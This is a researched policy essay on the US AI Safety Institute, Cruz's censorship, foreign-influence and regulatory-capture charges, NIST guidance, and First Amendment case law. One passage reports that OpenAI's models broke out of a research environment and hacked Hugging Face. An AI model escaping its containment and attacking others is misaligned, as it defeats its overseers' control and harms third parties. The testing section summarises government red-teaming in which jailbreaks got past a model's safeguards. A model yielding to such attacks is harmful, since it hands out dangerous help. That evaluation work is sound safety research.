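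FARA defines political activity broadly, and Cruz had plenty of evidence of it. The Centre's staff had commented on federal AI policies, spoken at a Senate forum and lobbied policymakers in Washington. The Centre belonged to the American institute's consortium, and NIST's draft on dual-use models cited the Centre's research several times. That same week the Centre was hosting an invitation-only conference in San Francisco with the UK AI Safety Institute, timed to begin on the day the international network's meeting ended. Cruz also noted that FARA's exemption for scholarship protects only groups that do nothing but scholarship.

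Cruz was less clear about whom he thought the Centre worked for. He wrote that it "qualifies as a 'principal of a foreign agent'", but under FARA the agent registers, not the principal. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024), took him to mean that foreigners controlled the Centre's American branch. Cruz called this branch a shell with a "virtual office" and noted that most of the Centre's directors were foreign citizens.

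That reading makes legal sense, but it narrows the accusation. It would mean only that a British charity had spoken through its own American branch. To show that the British government had secretly directed anyone, Cruz would have needed evidence that it gave instructions or substantial funding, but he cited only a research collaboration and a shared conference.

The link to censorship was weaker still. Because the Centre listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI, Cruz wrote that it "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy". But he described its conference as covering "severe risks" and "frontier AI safety frameworks", which are developers' plans for handling dangerous abilities in their most advanced models. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, his office also warned that a European approach would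 hurt the technology industry in Texas. Some of the letter was an ordinary argument against regulation.

Cruz asked Garland to provide any registration records, the department's correspondence with the Centre and its communications with foreign counterparts about a Justice Department AI initiative by December 12. The Centre said that it knew of the request and would "cooperate fully with the relevant authorities" if required. It called itself "a strictly independent organisation", according to FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*. Neither the Justice Department nor NIST immediately commented. The Justice Department does not appear to have taken any action against the Centre since.

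### "Safety" as a pretext

Cruz kept making the argument after the word "safety" was removed from the institute's name. On October 8, 2025, he held a hearing on jawboning, informal government pressure on private companies to restrict speech that the government could not lawfully ban. The Senate Commerce Committee announced the hearing in *Shut Your App* (2025). The hearing built on his staff's CISA report, published the week before.

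Cruz said that officials had made technology companies suppress what users wrote, "often under the guise of 'safety' or 'national security.'" He said the officials would start with foreign disinformation, then pursue Americans who repeated it, and end by suppressing speech that undermined the government's own positions. Two of the witnesses, Alex Berenson and Sean Davis, said this had happened to them. Berenson had lost his social media account after challenging the administration on COVID-19, and Davis had questioned the integrity of voting by mail.

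In his letter to Garland, Cruz had argued that the word "safety" was too broad. Here he accused officials of using it dishonestly, and he applied the charge specifically to NIST. He said the administration had "volun-told" AI developers, meaning it had left them no real choice, to let NIST test their products "for misinformation and 'harmful' speech".

If Cruz could support this claim, it would be the missing evidence that companies complied out of fear. His staff tried to support it in *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, which says that the institute had built "a testing apparatus", a program called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), to look for offensive content and other harms of speech. Leading AI companies had earlier made voluntary safety pledges to the White House, and according to the staff, the administration now "required" them to honor those pledges by submitting to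 ARIA's tests.

The sources in the staff's footnotes do not show that AI companies were compelled. They include a White House fact sheet on the pledges, a draft plan for ARIA's pilot tests and NIST's announcement of its voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The staff identify no threat or penalty and quote no AI company saying it felt forced. Companies might well keep quiet about being forced, but the same staff had asked social media companies about CISA and printed their replies, and their chapter on AI contains nothing similar.

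The staff made a better point about red-teaming, which used to mean attacking a computer system to find weaknesses that hackers could exploit. Biden's order defined AI red-teaming as a search for flaws, including "harmful or discriminatory outputs". A developer following this definition would therefore check its model's outputs as well as its security. The staff overreached when they added that the definition covered misinformation, because the passage they quote does not mention it.

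Cruz's staff were also more careful than he was about how far the administration had gone. They wrote that the administration "was beginning to establish" an apparatus capable of censoring AI, and that it "may have been only a matter of time" before it used one. A week later Cruz went beyond their findings and told the hearing that by controlling what went into and came out of AI, the administration "was deciding what information Americans could see and consume".

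They closed by recommending that Congress pass safeguards before considering any new AI regulation. The safeguards would stop existing federal programs, including the renamed center, from "curtailing speech in the name of addressing harms". Cruz therefore still saw a danger after Biden left office.

Cruz also applied this objection to Republicans. ABC had recently suspended the comedian Jimmy Kimmel's show after critical comments by Brendan Carr, Trump's chairman of the Federal Communications Commission. At the hearing, Cruz said that no official of either party should engage in jawboning, and he promised a bill, as Bloomberg Law's *Cruz Bill Takes Aim at Alleged Biden Censorship of Social Media* (2025) reported. At a second session, he asked representatives of Google and Meta why they had given in to the Biden White House.

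Cruz and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, did not introduce the bill until June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan bill targets government censorship threats* (2026), Wyden was more worried about Trump's threats against television companies, and the bill covers pressure applied through AI systems as well as social media. People could sue a federal agency or employee for damages over jawboning, even if the attempt to censor them had failed. Agencies would also have to give Congress certain communications with companies, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights*. The American Civil Liberties Union and several conservative groups supported the bill, and the Commerce Committee approved it on September 16, 2026.

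The bill is a better answer to Cruz's fears than closing the institute would have been. Officials who want to pressure an AI company can do so from the White House or almost any agency, as the social media story suggests, without a testing office at NIST. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* (2026) describes a law against coercion that leaves officials "free to speak, persuade, inform the public". Under such a law, government scientists could still tell a developer that its model gives out dangerous instructions, but could not threaten the company over its users' opinions.

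## Did the institute's work regulate speech?

The institute did not regulate speech and had no power to. The tests it published measured how well AI models could hack, answer biology questions and write software, and how easily users could trick one of the models into helping with crimes. Cruz's best evidence was advice from another part of NIST, whose staff suggested that developers filter out false content. No developer had to follow that suggestion, but the critics had a point, because a later official could have pressed companies to follow it.

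### Advice on bias and misinformation

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory wrote the AI Risk Management Framework before the institute existed. In the 2020 law on AI standards, Congress had told NIST to write a voluntary framework and to define the qualities that make AI trustworthy. Lawmakers put fairness and bias on the list, so NIST's work on bias began before Biden's order.

In the framework, NIST describes three sources of harmful bias: the institutions and society around an AI system, its data and calculations, and the thinking habits of the people who build and use it. NIST wants companies to evaluate fairness and bias and to document what they find, but this guidance is too general to be of much use to a censor.

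The detailed advice is in the Generative AI Profile, NIST's July 2024 companion to its original AI framework. The Profile is cited here as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) because its full title begins with the framework's name. NIST staff wrote the Profile with help from a public working group and listed the agency's AI Innovation Lab, not the institute, as the contact. But they also thanked Elham Tabassi, who was by then the institute's chief technology officer, so the two offices had some connection.

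The Profile lists twelve risks, beginning with help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Three of the others bear directly on the dispute over speech: hateful content, harmful bias and "information integrity".

NIST's main example of bias is image generators that show too few women, racial minorities and people with disabilities when users ask for pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers or judges. NIST also warns about models that work less well in some languages and dialects. It suggests measuring stereotypes and hateful content with standard tests, reviewing how developers filter hate speech out of training data, and adjusting models to reduce bias in their output. In a footnote, NIST acknowledges that people can disagree about when a difference between groups counts as a harm.

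On false information, NIST suggests that organizations:

- check the facts in what a system generates, especially when they come from several sources or unknown ones;
- use tools that can spot "patterns associated with misinformation or manipulation";
- review output for "harmful content, potential misinformation", weapons information and intimate images made without consent;
- install filters against "inappropriate, harmful, false, illegal, or violent content";
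- plan how to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk, including a risk to information integrity.

The critics' best documentary evidence is the word "false" in NIST's advice on filters. A company cannot block false content without deciding what is false, and NIST did not explain how to decide when experts disagree, so Cruz's complaint about vague terms fits this passage well. NIST also took its definition of information integrity from a 2022 White House research plan, which was unlikely to reassure critics who already distrusted Biden's White House.

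The advice is less alarming in context. Much of it is about factual errors that companies have their own reasons to prevent, such as a faulty summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. NIST's examples of disinformation are deepfakes and a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market, not opinions about elections or vaccines. NIST defines misinformation and disinformation as false, inaccurate or misleading content. The word "misleading" leaves some room for abuse, but less than "malinformation", the term that let officials object to true statements.

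In a letter to Attorney General Garland published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz wrote that the administration was "imposing similar censorship-enabling restrictions" to Europe's, and he gave the Profile as an example. The Profile imposed nothing, since NIST left each organization to decide which suggestions applied to it. Companies did not have to report which ones they had adopted, and NIST could not require them to.

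Other bodies can give NIST's voluntary guidance more force than NIST can. The Republican-controlled Committee on House Administration (2024) "directed adherence to the NIST AI Framework" in its work on AI in the legislative branch, because it expected the framework to become a standard. Colorado's 2024 AI law offered a defense against some discrimination claims to companies that followed the framework and fixed the problem themselves. Cruz was right that voluntary guidance can become something people are expected to follow. But in both cases elected lawmakers made the decision, and they were not trying to control misinformation.

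### Synthetic content and misuse

The institute was more directly involved in NIST AI 100-4, a report on synthetic content (text, images, audio and video generated by AI) that Biden's order had asked for. NIST published a draft in April 2024, and the institute released the final version that November. NIST AI 100-4 surveys ways to show where content came from, such as watermarks and records attached to a file. It also covers software that detects AI-generated content, and methods to stop a model from producing sexual images of children, or of real adults without their consent. It presents these as options and does not require anyone to use them.

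Most of the techniques deal with where content came from, not whether it is true. A watermark can show that AI generated a picture of a senator, but it doesn't affect whether people may criticize the senator. Labels could still affect speech if they exposed someone who wanted to stay anonymous. In the Profile, NIST recommended privacy technology to reduce the risk of tracing AI-generated content back to individuals.

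The advice on sexual images does involve blocking content, but Cruz did not object to that in principle. He sponsored the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The law is much more forceful than anything NIST wrote. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

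When the international network of safety institutes met in San Francisco in November 2024, the Commerce Department announced more than $11 million in commitments for research on synthetic content. The US government's share was $3.8 million from the US Agency for International Development, for work on safe AI abroad that included this research. The rest came from Australia, South Korea and private funders such as the Knight Foundation. House Republicans who disliked the National Science Foundation's grants for studying misinformation could object to this money for the same reason. But the grants paid for research and gave nobody power over what a model or its users could say.

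The institute's own main guidance was NIST AI 800-1, a draft on the misuse of dual-use foundation models. The institute wanted developers to predict how people might misuse a model, protect it from theft, test it, and manage the risks before releasing it, then watch for misuse and respond to it after release. It was concerned about biological weapons, cyberattacks and the same kinds of sexual images.

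This guidance does affect what a model will say, because a developer that follows it will train the model to refuse some requests. A strict civil libertarian might object even to a model withholding a recipe for a nerve agent, since the recipe is information. Cruz's complaint, however, was about officials who suppress disfavored opinions, and the draft contained very little that would help them do so. It was also voluntary and unfinished, and the institute issued a second draft for comment in January 2025. The closest thing to enforcement was the requirement in Biden's order to report safety test results, and Trump soon revoked that order.

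### What the institute tested

In late 2024 the institute published the results of full tests of two commercial models: an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. It worked with the UK AI Safety Institute, although each ran its own tests. Before the models were released, both institutes had access to them for a limited time and gave the companies their findings.

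The testers asked the models questions with known answers. They also set them up as agents, programs that use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. With Claude, they tried to get around the safeguards as well. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* give the American institute's main results, with the score of the best comparison model in parentheses here:

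| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 40 public hacking challenges solved | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Average improvement made to other AI models, where 100% is the most that humans achieved | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Multiple-choice questions on biology research | Below human experts on most sets of questions | About level with the best comparison models |
| Resistance to attempts to get around safeguards | Attackers succeeded in most cases | Not tested |

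The hacking challenges came from public competitions in which players search a computer system for a hidden piece of text. In their technical report on Claude, the American and British institutes counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten tries (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The American institute's main biology test had 1,166 questions about practical matters such as interpreting DNA sequences and fixing faulty laboratory procedures, and none about biological weapons. In their report on o1, the institutes tested the same three kinds of ability but not safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

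CISA and the National Security Agency helped with the hacking tests of o1. CISA was doing its original job, cybersecurity, though its involvement might look suspicious to some readers given Cruz's charges against it.

Only the safeguards test dealt with what a model should refuse to say. The American institute took the test's requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful prompts, and used three categories: cybercrime; chemical and biological weapons and drugs; and other illegal activities. It left out HarmBench's category for misinformation and disinformation, which suggests that it was not trying to police opinions.

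When the testers asked directly for harmful help, 98 percent of Claude's answers got the lowest possible score for helpfulness. The testers then tried four jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. With each one, at least half of the answers scored 4 or 5 out of 5, meaning they gave fairly detailed help.

The testers used an AI model to grade Claude's answers by whether the attack had worked. They told it to give a low score to any essay that hedged or presented "both sides", because such an essay was of little use to the attacker. The instruction looks bad out of context, but the testers were not penalizing Claude for being balanced.

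The British testers also included requests related to terrorism, violence, fraud and self-harm. Asking for help with an attack is quite different from expressing an unpopular opinion, even though terrorism can be close to politics.

NIST wrote that the jailbroken model had given "answers that should have been prevented", so a government agency was judging what a model should not say. In the same summary, NIST conceded that "what qualifies as a harmful request is often subjective" and that companies and countries draw the line in different places. Critics could have quoted that concession to support their case. The institute limited this problem by choosing requests that almost everyone would want a model to refuse. The tests gave it no power to block a release, and the two institutes warned readers not to treat the results as showing whether Claude was "safe or appropriate for release".

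Voluntary testing can still change what a model says. OpenAI later reported that voluntary work with the renamed center and its British counterpart had strengthened the safeguards in OpenAI's products. The center helped to secure AI agents, and the British body tested safeguards against biological misuse. Critics were right that a government office could influence a model's answers without any legal power over the company. But to show that the office regulated speech, they would need an example of it using that influence against lawful opinions.

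The institute also joined its British and Singaporean counterparts in a smaller exercise, testing Meta's Llama 3.1 on math problems, reading comprehension and general exam questions in fourteen languages. NIST said the main purpose was to practice testing together. Some of the exam questions cover government and foreign policy and have textbook answers, and they are the closest the institute's published tests came to politics.

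Cruz's staff had pointed to another program, ARIA, as the means of finding offensive speech. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory ran ARIA, although the institute was supposed to benefit from the results. For the first pilot, the laboratory chose three harmless tasks: discussing television shows without giving away the plot, planning meals and describing places to visit. ARIA was meant to study AI's effects on society, so rounds after the pilot might have covered more sensitive subjects.

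### Google Gemini's historical images

In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini drew Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms and American founding fathers of several races. Within days, Google stopped it from generating pictures of people. In their December 2024 report, Jordan's staff suggested that federal pressure had led to the inaccurate images. If they were right, this would be the missing example of a developer changing a model's output to please the government.

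Some circumstantial evidence supports the idea. In July 2023 Google and other AI companies made voluntary pledges to the White House, including one to research how to avoid harmful bias and discrimination. That October, Biden ordered agencies to fight discrimination by AI systems. Google also had good reason to stay on good terms with the government, which was suing it in two antitrust cases. An executive who wanted to please Washington in late 2023 would have known that bias was one of its concerns.

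Google gave a simpler explanation. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, wrote that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Companies were making this kind of adjustment before the White House asked for pledges. In July 2022, six months before NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework and a year before the pledges, OpenAI announced that its image generator, DALL·E 2, would show more diverse people when a user did not specify race or gender. Journalists and researchers had criticized image generators for producing stereotypes, and companies that sell products worldwide had a commercial reason to respond.

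In any case, the institute is unlikely to have caused Google's mistake. It got its first director only that month, and it had no testing agreement with Google. NIST did not publish even a draft of the Generative AI Profile until April. The profile's advice about images of chief executives and judges could lead a careless developer to make a similar mistake, but it came too late to have caused Google's.

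Jordan's staff do not seem to have had proof, since in March 2025 he was still asking Google's parent company for its communications with the Biden administration. Someone in the White House may have pressed Google over bias in private, but the public evidence for this is much weaker than Zuckerberg's statement about Facebook.

### When cooperation becomes coercion

The First Amendment restricts the government and leaves private companies free to decide what their products say. Officials may try to persuade a company to change its mind, but they may not use threats to make it suppress speech the government could not lawfully ban.

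The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* in 1963. Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from indecent books. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone, but it sent distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer would then visit to ask what the distributor had done. One large distributor stopped supplying the books. The state argued that the commission only gave advice. Justice William Brennan wrote that "people do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats," and the Court found that the commission ran an unconstitutional system of informal censorship.

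Cruz's supporters could cite *Bantam Books* to argue that NIST could have regulated speech even without regulatory power. The Rhode Island commission in that case also had no formal power over books, but it made threats, and NIST's guidance contains nothing similar.

In May 2024, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* that the National Rifle Association could pursue its claim against Maria Vullo, who had regulated insurers and banks in New York. The NRA said she had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because she disliked its views on guns. According to its complaint, she told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would go easier on unrelated violations if they cooperated. The test was whether a reasonable person would take the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's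 wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory power, whether the company perceived a threat and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. No single factor is required.

A month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the people suing over social media censorship had to show that officials caused the platforms to restrict their posts and were likely to do it again. Six justices found that they had not. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate content, and some had restricted similar posts before the officials got involved. A lower court had also thought that the government could be responsible for a company's decisions if it became deeply enough entangled in them, even without a threat. The Supreme Court reversed that court's ruling but did not decide whether or when entanglement alone is enough. That question matters for an office like the institute because it worked closely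 with companies that had volunteered.

### A company reads NIST's advice

Suppose that in August 2024 a company with a popular chatbot reads the Generative AI Profile's suggestion about filtering "false" content. When users ask where COVID-19 came from, its chatbot describes both the natural-origin theory and the theory that the virus escaped from a laboratory. A cautious manager proposes blocking the laboratory theory.

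A decision the company makes on its own raises no legal issue. It can ignore the suggestion, and NIST will probably never know. It can also block the theory, which would be a poor decision, but the company's rather than NIST's. Under the factors in *Vullo*, NIST has used a mild tone, has no power over the company and has mentioned no consequences. A company that felt threatened would have trouble persuading a judge that the feeling was reasonable.

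It would not change much if a NIST scientist telephoned to recommend the filter, because scientists may argue for their own advice. It would also matter that the advice is general. NIST had no particular company or answer in mind, while the White House aides whom the House Judiciary Committee accused had gone after content on particular companies' services.

Now suppose the call comes from a political appointee elsewhere in the Commerce Department. He asks why the chatbot still repeats the laboratory theory, then mentions that the company has an export license application pending. The department controls exports of advanced chips, so it can do real damage to an AI company even though NIST cannot. A court could easily find this was a threat, as in *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*. It would not matter that NIST had called its advice voluntary, because the official would be using the Profile as a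 pretext for a demand he had no right to make.

Most of the difficult cases would fall between these two calls. The official might never mention the license, but the company might think of it anyway. If the company then blocked the theory, a user who wanted to sue would first have to learn about the call. After *Murthy*, she would also have to show that the company acted because of the call, and not because its lawyers were nervous or its advertisers had complained. The company could undermine most of her case by saying it had made its own decision. Critics could therefore fairly say that the lack of a successful lawsuit is weak evidence that no pressure took place.

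There is no public evidence that anyone at the institute made such a call, or that anyone in the Commerce Department used NIST's advice in this way. Unless some emerges, the charge that the institute was already censoring AI fails. Its guidance was about weapons, cyberattacks and sexual abuse. The institute left misinformation out of its safeguards test and could not require a company to do anything.

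The warning about the future is better founded. NIST had put a vague suggestion about false content into an official document, and NIST belonged to a department with real power over AI companies. Biden's October 2024 memorandum had also made bias and freedom of expression possible subjects for safety testing. Senate Commerce Committee staff made this argument in their work on CISA, asking lawmakers considering new AI agencies to remember how CISA had changed. Because no law set out the institute's job, a different director or president could have made that job more political without new legislation.

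Lawmakers could respond to that danger by closing the institute or by limiting what it may test. In July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation from the framework, which dealt with the vague wording. But the renamed center went on to measure political content in Chinese models, which the institute had never done in its published tests, so the risk was not limited to one party or one definition of safety.

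## Would the institute have protected large AI companies from competition?

The largest AI companies asked Congress to make the institute permanent, and the institute's head of AI safety had worked for one of them. Cruz therefore had some grounds for suspecting regulatory capture. But the institute had no power to impose requirements, so it could not directly drive smaller companies out of the market. The more realistic danger was that lawmakers, government buyers or courts would later turn its advice into requirements that only large companies could easily afford.

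### Cruz's account of capture

Cruz explained how he thought capture worked in the opening statement he prepared for the committee vote on July 31, 2024, which the Senate Commerce Committee published. He described a sequence:

1. "Wealthy and well-connected AI entrepreneurs" and their corporate allies exaggerate how powerful and dangerous their products are, and say the government must save them from themselves.
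2. They place former employees in the executive branch and Congress to write frameworks and bills on using those products responsibly.
3. They applaud the government for creating a bureaucracy to control the risks.
4. The resulting regulation protects them from competition.

He also expected consultants and contractors to get rich from the new rules, and innovation to move to China.

On the first step, Cruz said the existential dangers were "all theoretical" and that AI had never caused such damage. That was true, but he also accepted that AI created cybersecurity risks worth guarding against, and hacking ability was one of the main things the institute tested. Even if companies could profit from warning about those risks, the risks soon became less theoretical. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out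 of a research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

Cruz was attacking "overly broad AI regulation", but the bill to authorize the institute imposed no new duties on companies. One of the other bills the committee approved that day would have required companies that deploy "critical-impact" AI to do detailed risk assessments, the newsletter Transformer reported. Cruz's argument fits that bill much better, although a fellow Republican, John Thune of South Dakota, had written it with Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

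### Vance, the investors and the free-market groups

Cruz had made the argument three weeks earlier at a hearing on privacy and AI. He warned that "supposedly optional" guidance would protect "giant incumbent operators", according to the official transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2025). He said that some of the people writing the guidance had recently worked for big technology companies and hoped to work for them again.

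JD Vance accepted that some safety worries were legitimate, such as chatbots that help predators reach children, but he feared that these worries would be used to justify rules that "entrench the tech incumbents that we already have". He noted that the chief executives who warned Congress about terrible dangers often ran companies already ahead in AI.

Vance asked Morgan Reed, the president of a trade group for app developers, about this. Reed replied that any company with a large compliance staff normally looks for ways to prepare for new rules. His explanation is less sinister than Cruz's, since a company that expects regulation may welcome early guidance without wanting to hurt its rivals.

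Senator Eric Schmitt of Missouri went further than Vance and described an "unholy alliance" between the administration and big technology companies. He believed they supported sweeping rules because only the largest companies could comply with them. Neither Cruz's opening statement nor Vance's questions mentioned the institute.

Most of the small businesses that came up at the hearing use AI rather than build it. Reed described a construction company that uses AI to write ten contract bids in the time it once took to write one. Such a company would never have sent a model to the institute. Cruz's theory applies only to competing startups that train their own advanced models, and there are far fewer of those.

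Vance's distrust of large technology companies was not just partisan. Roll Call (2024) reported that he had praised Lina Khan, Biden's chair of the Federal Trade Commission, as the best person in the administration. He was also a former venture capitalist, and Third Way, a center-left think tank, notes that Marc Andreessen had invested in Vance's firm, Narya Capital.

Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, were the best-known advocates of what they called "little tech". In July 2024 they argued that startups needed political protection from regulation shaped by large companies. Their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, makes money when its startups grow, so it gains if they face fewer rules. But Andreessen also had interests on the other side, as a board member of Meta, one of the large companies that endorsed the institute.

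Investors had made a similar case before the institute existed. In September 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted a blog post whose author expected AI to become an existential risk within decades but opposed regulating it yet, partly because regulation would favor big incumbents. The objection therefore does not require Cruz's first step, since someone can believe the danger is real and still expect large companies to benefit from the response to it.

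Free-market groups first objected to licensing, a clearer target than the institute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in May 2023 that the government license powerful AI models. Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* called this "Sam Altman's regulatory moat" and warned of significant compliance costs. Licensing can keep rivals out because nobody may build the product without a license.

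Paul Winfree made the argument about the institute in his National Review article. Neil Chilson (2025) of the Abundance Institute, another free-market group, made it more generally to a House subcommittee, saying lawmakers could best expand competition by removing old regulatory barriers and "resisting the impulse to raise new ones".

### Why compliance can favor large companies

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep out new competitors. Regulation can do this by imposing fixed costs, which are about the same for a company of any size. A developer needs roughly the same lawyers, testers and paperwork to comply with a safety rule whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

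Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that a rule requires model testing and documentation that cost any developer $4 million a year. A large company with $4 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue to comply. A startup with $20 million in revenue and a $2 million profit would spend 20 percent of its revenue and end up with a $2 million loss.

The large company may even profit from the rule, which might lead its executives to ask for it. If five such startups close and half of their combined $100 million in sales goes to the large company, it gains $50 million in revenue. At a profit margin of 20 percent, that is $10 million in extra profit, compared with the $4 million the rule cost it.

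The result depends heavily on who has to comply:

| Who must pay for the tests | Large company | Startup |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer | Pays $4 million but may gain customers | Loses $2 million a year |
| Only companies with revenue above $500 million | Pays $4 million | Keeps its $2 million profit |
| Only companies that sell to the government | Pays $4 million if it wants the work | Keeps its profit but probably gives up government sales |
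| Nobody | Decides for itself | Decides for itself |

The institute's arrangements matched the last row of the table, since a startup could ignore its guidance, decline testing and still sell its product. To show that the institute would protect large companies, Cruz needed to explain how these arrangements would lead to those in one of the other rows.

NIST's guidance could plausibly put companies that do not follow it at a disadvantage in several ways. A federal agency could refuse to buy their AI. An insurer could charge them more. After an accident, a court could treat the guidance as a description of what a careful company does, so a startup that had ignored it would be more likely to lose. Colorado had already given some legal protection to companies that followed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. In 2025, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Cruz also argued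 that the audits and risk assessments encouraged by Biden's order had inspired similar efforts in the states.

Advice can therefore become compulsory, but compulsory rules do not always hurt small companies. The main compulsory rule of the period, Biden's requirement to report safety tests, covered models trained with more computing power than most startups could afford.

A common standard can also save small companies money. Cruz and the Trump administration later argued that AI companies needed one national standard instead of many state laws. Roll Call (2025) reported a complaint at a September 2025 hearing on Cruz's AI plan that varying state laws give "more power" to bigger companies with the resources to comply. Reed had said much the same about state privacy laws. By the same reasoning, a single set of tests from NIST might help small companies.

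Free public tests could help newcomers in the same way. Suppose a bank wants evidence that a startup's model is secure. A large developer has its own testing team and a well-known name, while the startup might have to spend $500,000 designing a test the bank would trust. If NIST publishes a good test that costs $50,000 to run, the startup saves $450,000, which matters far more to it than to its larger rival.

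Even mandatory rules don't necessarily keep small competitors out of a market. Kahn pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, although they must all follow safety and labor rules that big chains can probably handle more easily. The comparison is limited because opening a restaurant is much cheaper than training a frontier model. But because training is so expensive, compliance would be a small part of the cost of competing with OpenAI.

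### Who wanted the institute and who took part

Cruz was right that large companies applauded. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the bill to authorize the institute the same week he spoke, according to Transformer. Anthropic and Google had joined them by October, when ITI and ARI sent their letter to congressional leaders.

The October letter also had signers that would have been unlikely to support a plan to crush small developers. They included Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing AI models that anyone can download, and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds such models and gives them away. Cohere and Clarifai, which also signed, are much smaller than Google or Microsoft. Another signer, the consumer group Public Knowledge, has often supported tougher antitrust action against large technology companies. Two venture capital firms that back young companies, A.Capital and SV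 Angel, signed too, so startup investors were divided.

Some of these signers may have misjudged their own interests, and large companies could still have gained the most. But a company might have supported the institute for reasons other than regulatory capture. It might have wanted one national standard, hoped that government tests would reassure customers, or signed because the bill cost it nothing.

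Cruz's own AI proposals later drew similar backers. In 2025 he proposed an AI framework and a bill, the SANDBOX Act, that would let companies seek relief from federal rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* includes Meta, Microsoft and ITI, the trade group that helped organize the October letter, as well as Andreessen Horowitz and Americans for Prosperity. If support from large companies proved capture, Cruz's plan would count as captured too.

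Companies could more plausibly have influenced the institute through its consortium, because consortium members worked on the guidelines. Membership was open to any organization that could contribute expertise, products, data or models, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). NIST received more than 600 letters of interest, and the consortium began with just over 200 members.

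The list that NIST (2024) published at the launch included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. It also included dozens of universities, the labor federation AFL-CIO's technology institute, the New York Public Library, the state of Kansas and a seed company called Beck's Superior Hybrids. Supporters of openly shared software were also on the list, including Hugging Face, EleutherAI, the Free Software Foundation and the Linux Foundation's AI group. White, Malaika and colleagues, writing for the Linux Foundation's group, welcomed the chance to help create science-based standards.

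A long membership list does not show which members had the most influence. Google can assign several specialists to a working group for a year, while a ten-person startup may struggle to send anyone to a meeting. Members' influence would have been much easier to judge if the institute had published whose suggestions it adopted and why.

The list gives some support to Cruz's remark about consultants. Accenture, Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG, PwC and Booz Allen Hamilton were all members. So were small companies such as BABL AI and Credo AI, which sell help with auditing or managing AI systems. Both the large firms and the small ones would likely gain if every company came to feel that it needed its models tested.

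### Staff and outside influence

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who became the institute's head of AI safety, best fits the second step in Cruz's account, in which former company employees work in government. The leaders appointed with him included university researchers and a Commerce Department official, according to FedScoop.

Hiring from AI companies is hard to avoid, because most people with experience testing frontier models gained it there. These hires may favor a former employer or one they hope to join. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic after leaving the institute in 2025. Her move lends some support to Cruz's warning about officials who hope for jobs in the industry, but there is no public evidence that it affected any of her government decisions.

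The NIST employees who reportedly objected to Christiano had a different worry. According to anonymous sources cited by VentureBeat in March 2024, they were angry about his expected appointment because they feared that his links to effective altruism would damage the institute's objectivity. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many consider advanced AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended Christiano as "extremely qualified" for work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

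This complaint was about ideas, not profits. An institute run by people who worry too much about catastrophe might waste money or recommend excessive precautions, but it would not necessarily help OpenAI and might well annoy it.

Cruz tended to combine the two complaints. In the summer of 2024 he opened an inquiry into a program that lets universities, nonprofits and some other organizations lend staff to federal agencies while paying their salaries. He fairly criticized the program for not requiring agencies to report these arrangements to the government's personnel office. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin. Officials*, he also cited a report that Dustin Moskovitz was paying for AI fellows at several agencies, including the Commerce Department.

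Cruz called Moskovitz a "Facebook billionaire" and concluded that large AI companies were shaping policy from the inside. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, but he had left many years earlier and become a major funder of effective altruist causes. He had also invested in Anthropic, so he had a commercial interest in AI. But a fellow paid by a philanthropist is different from one sent by Facebook, and Cruz did not identify any fellows who worked at the institute.

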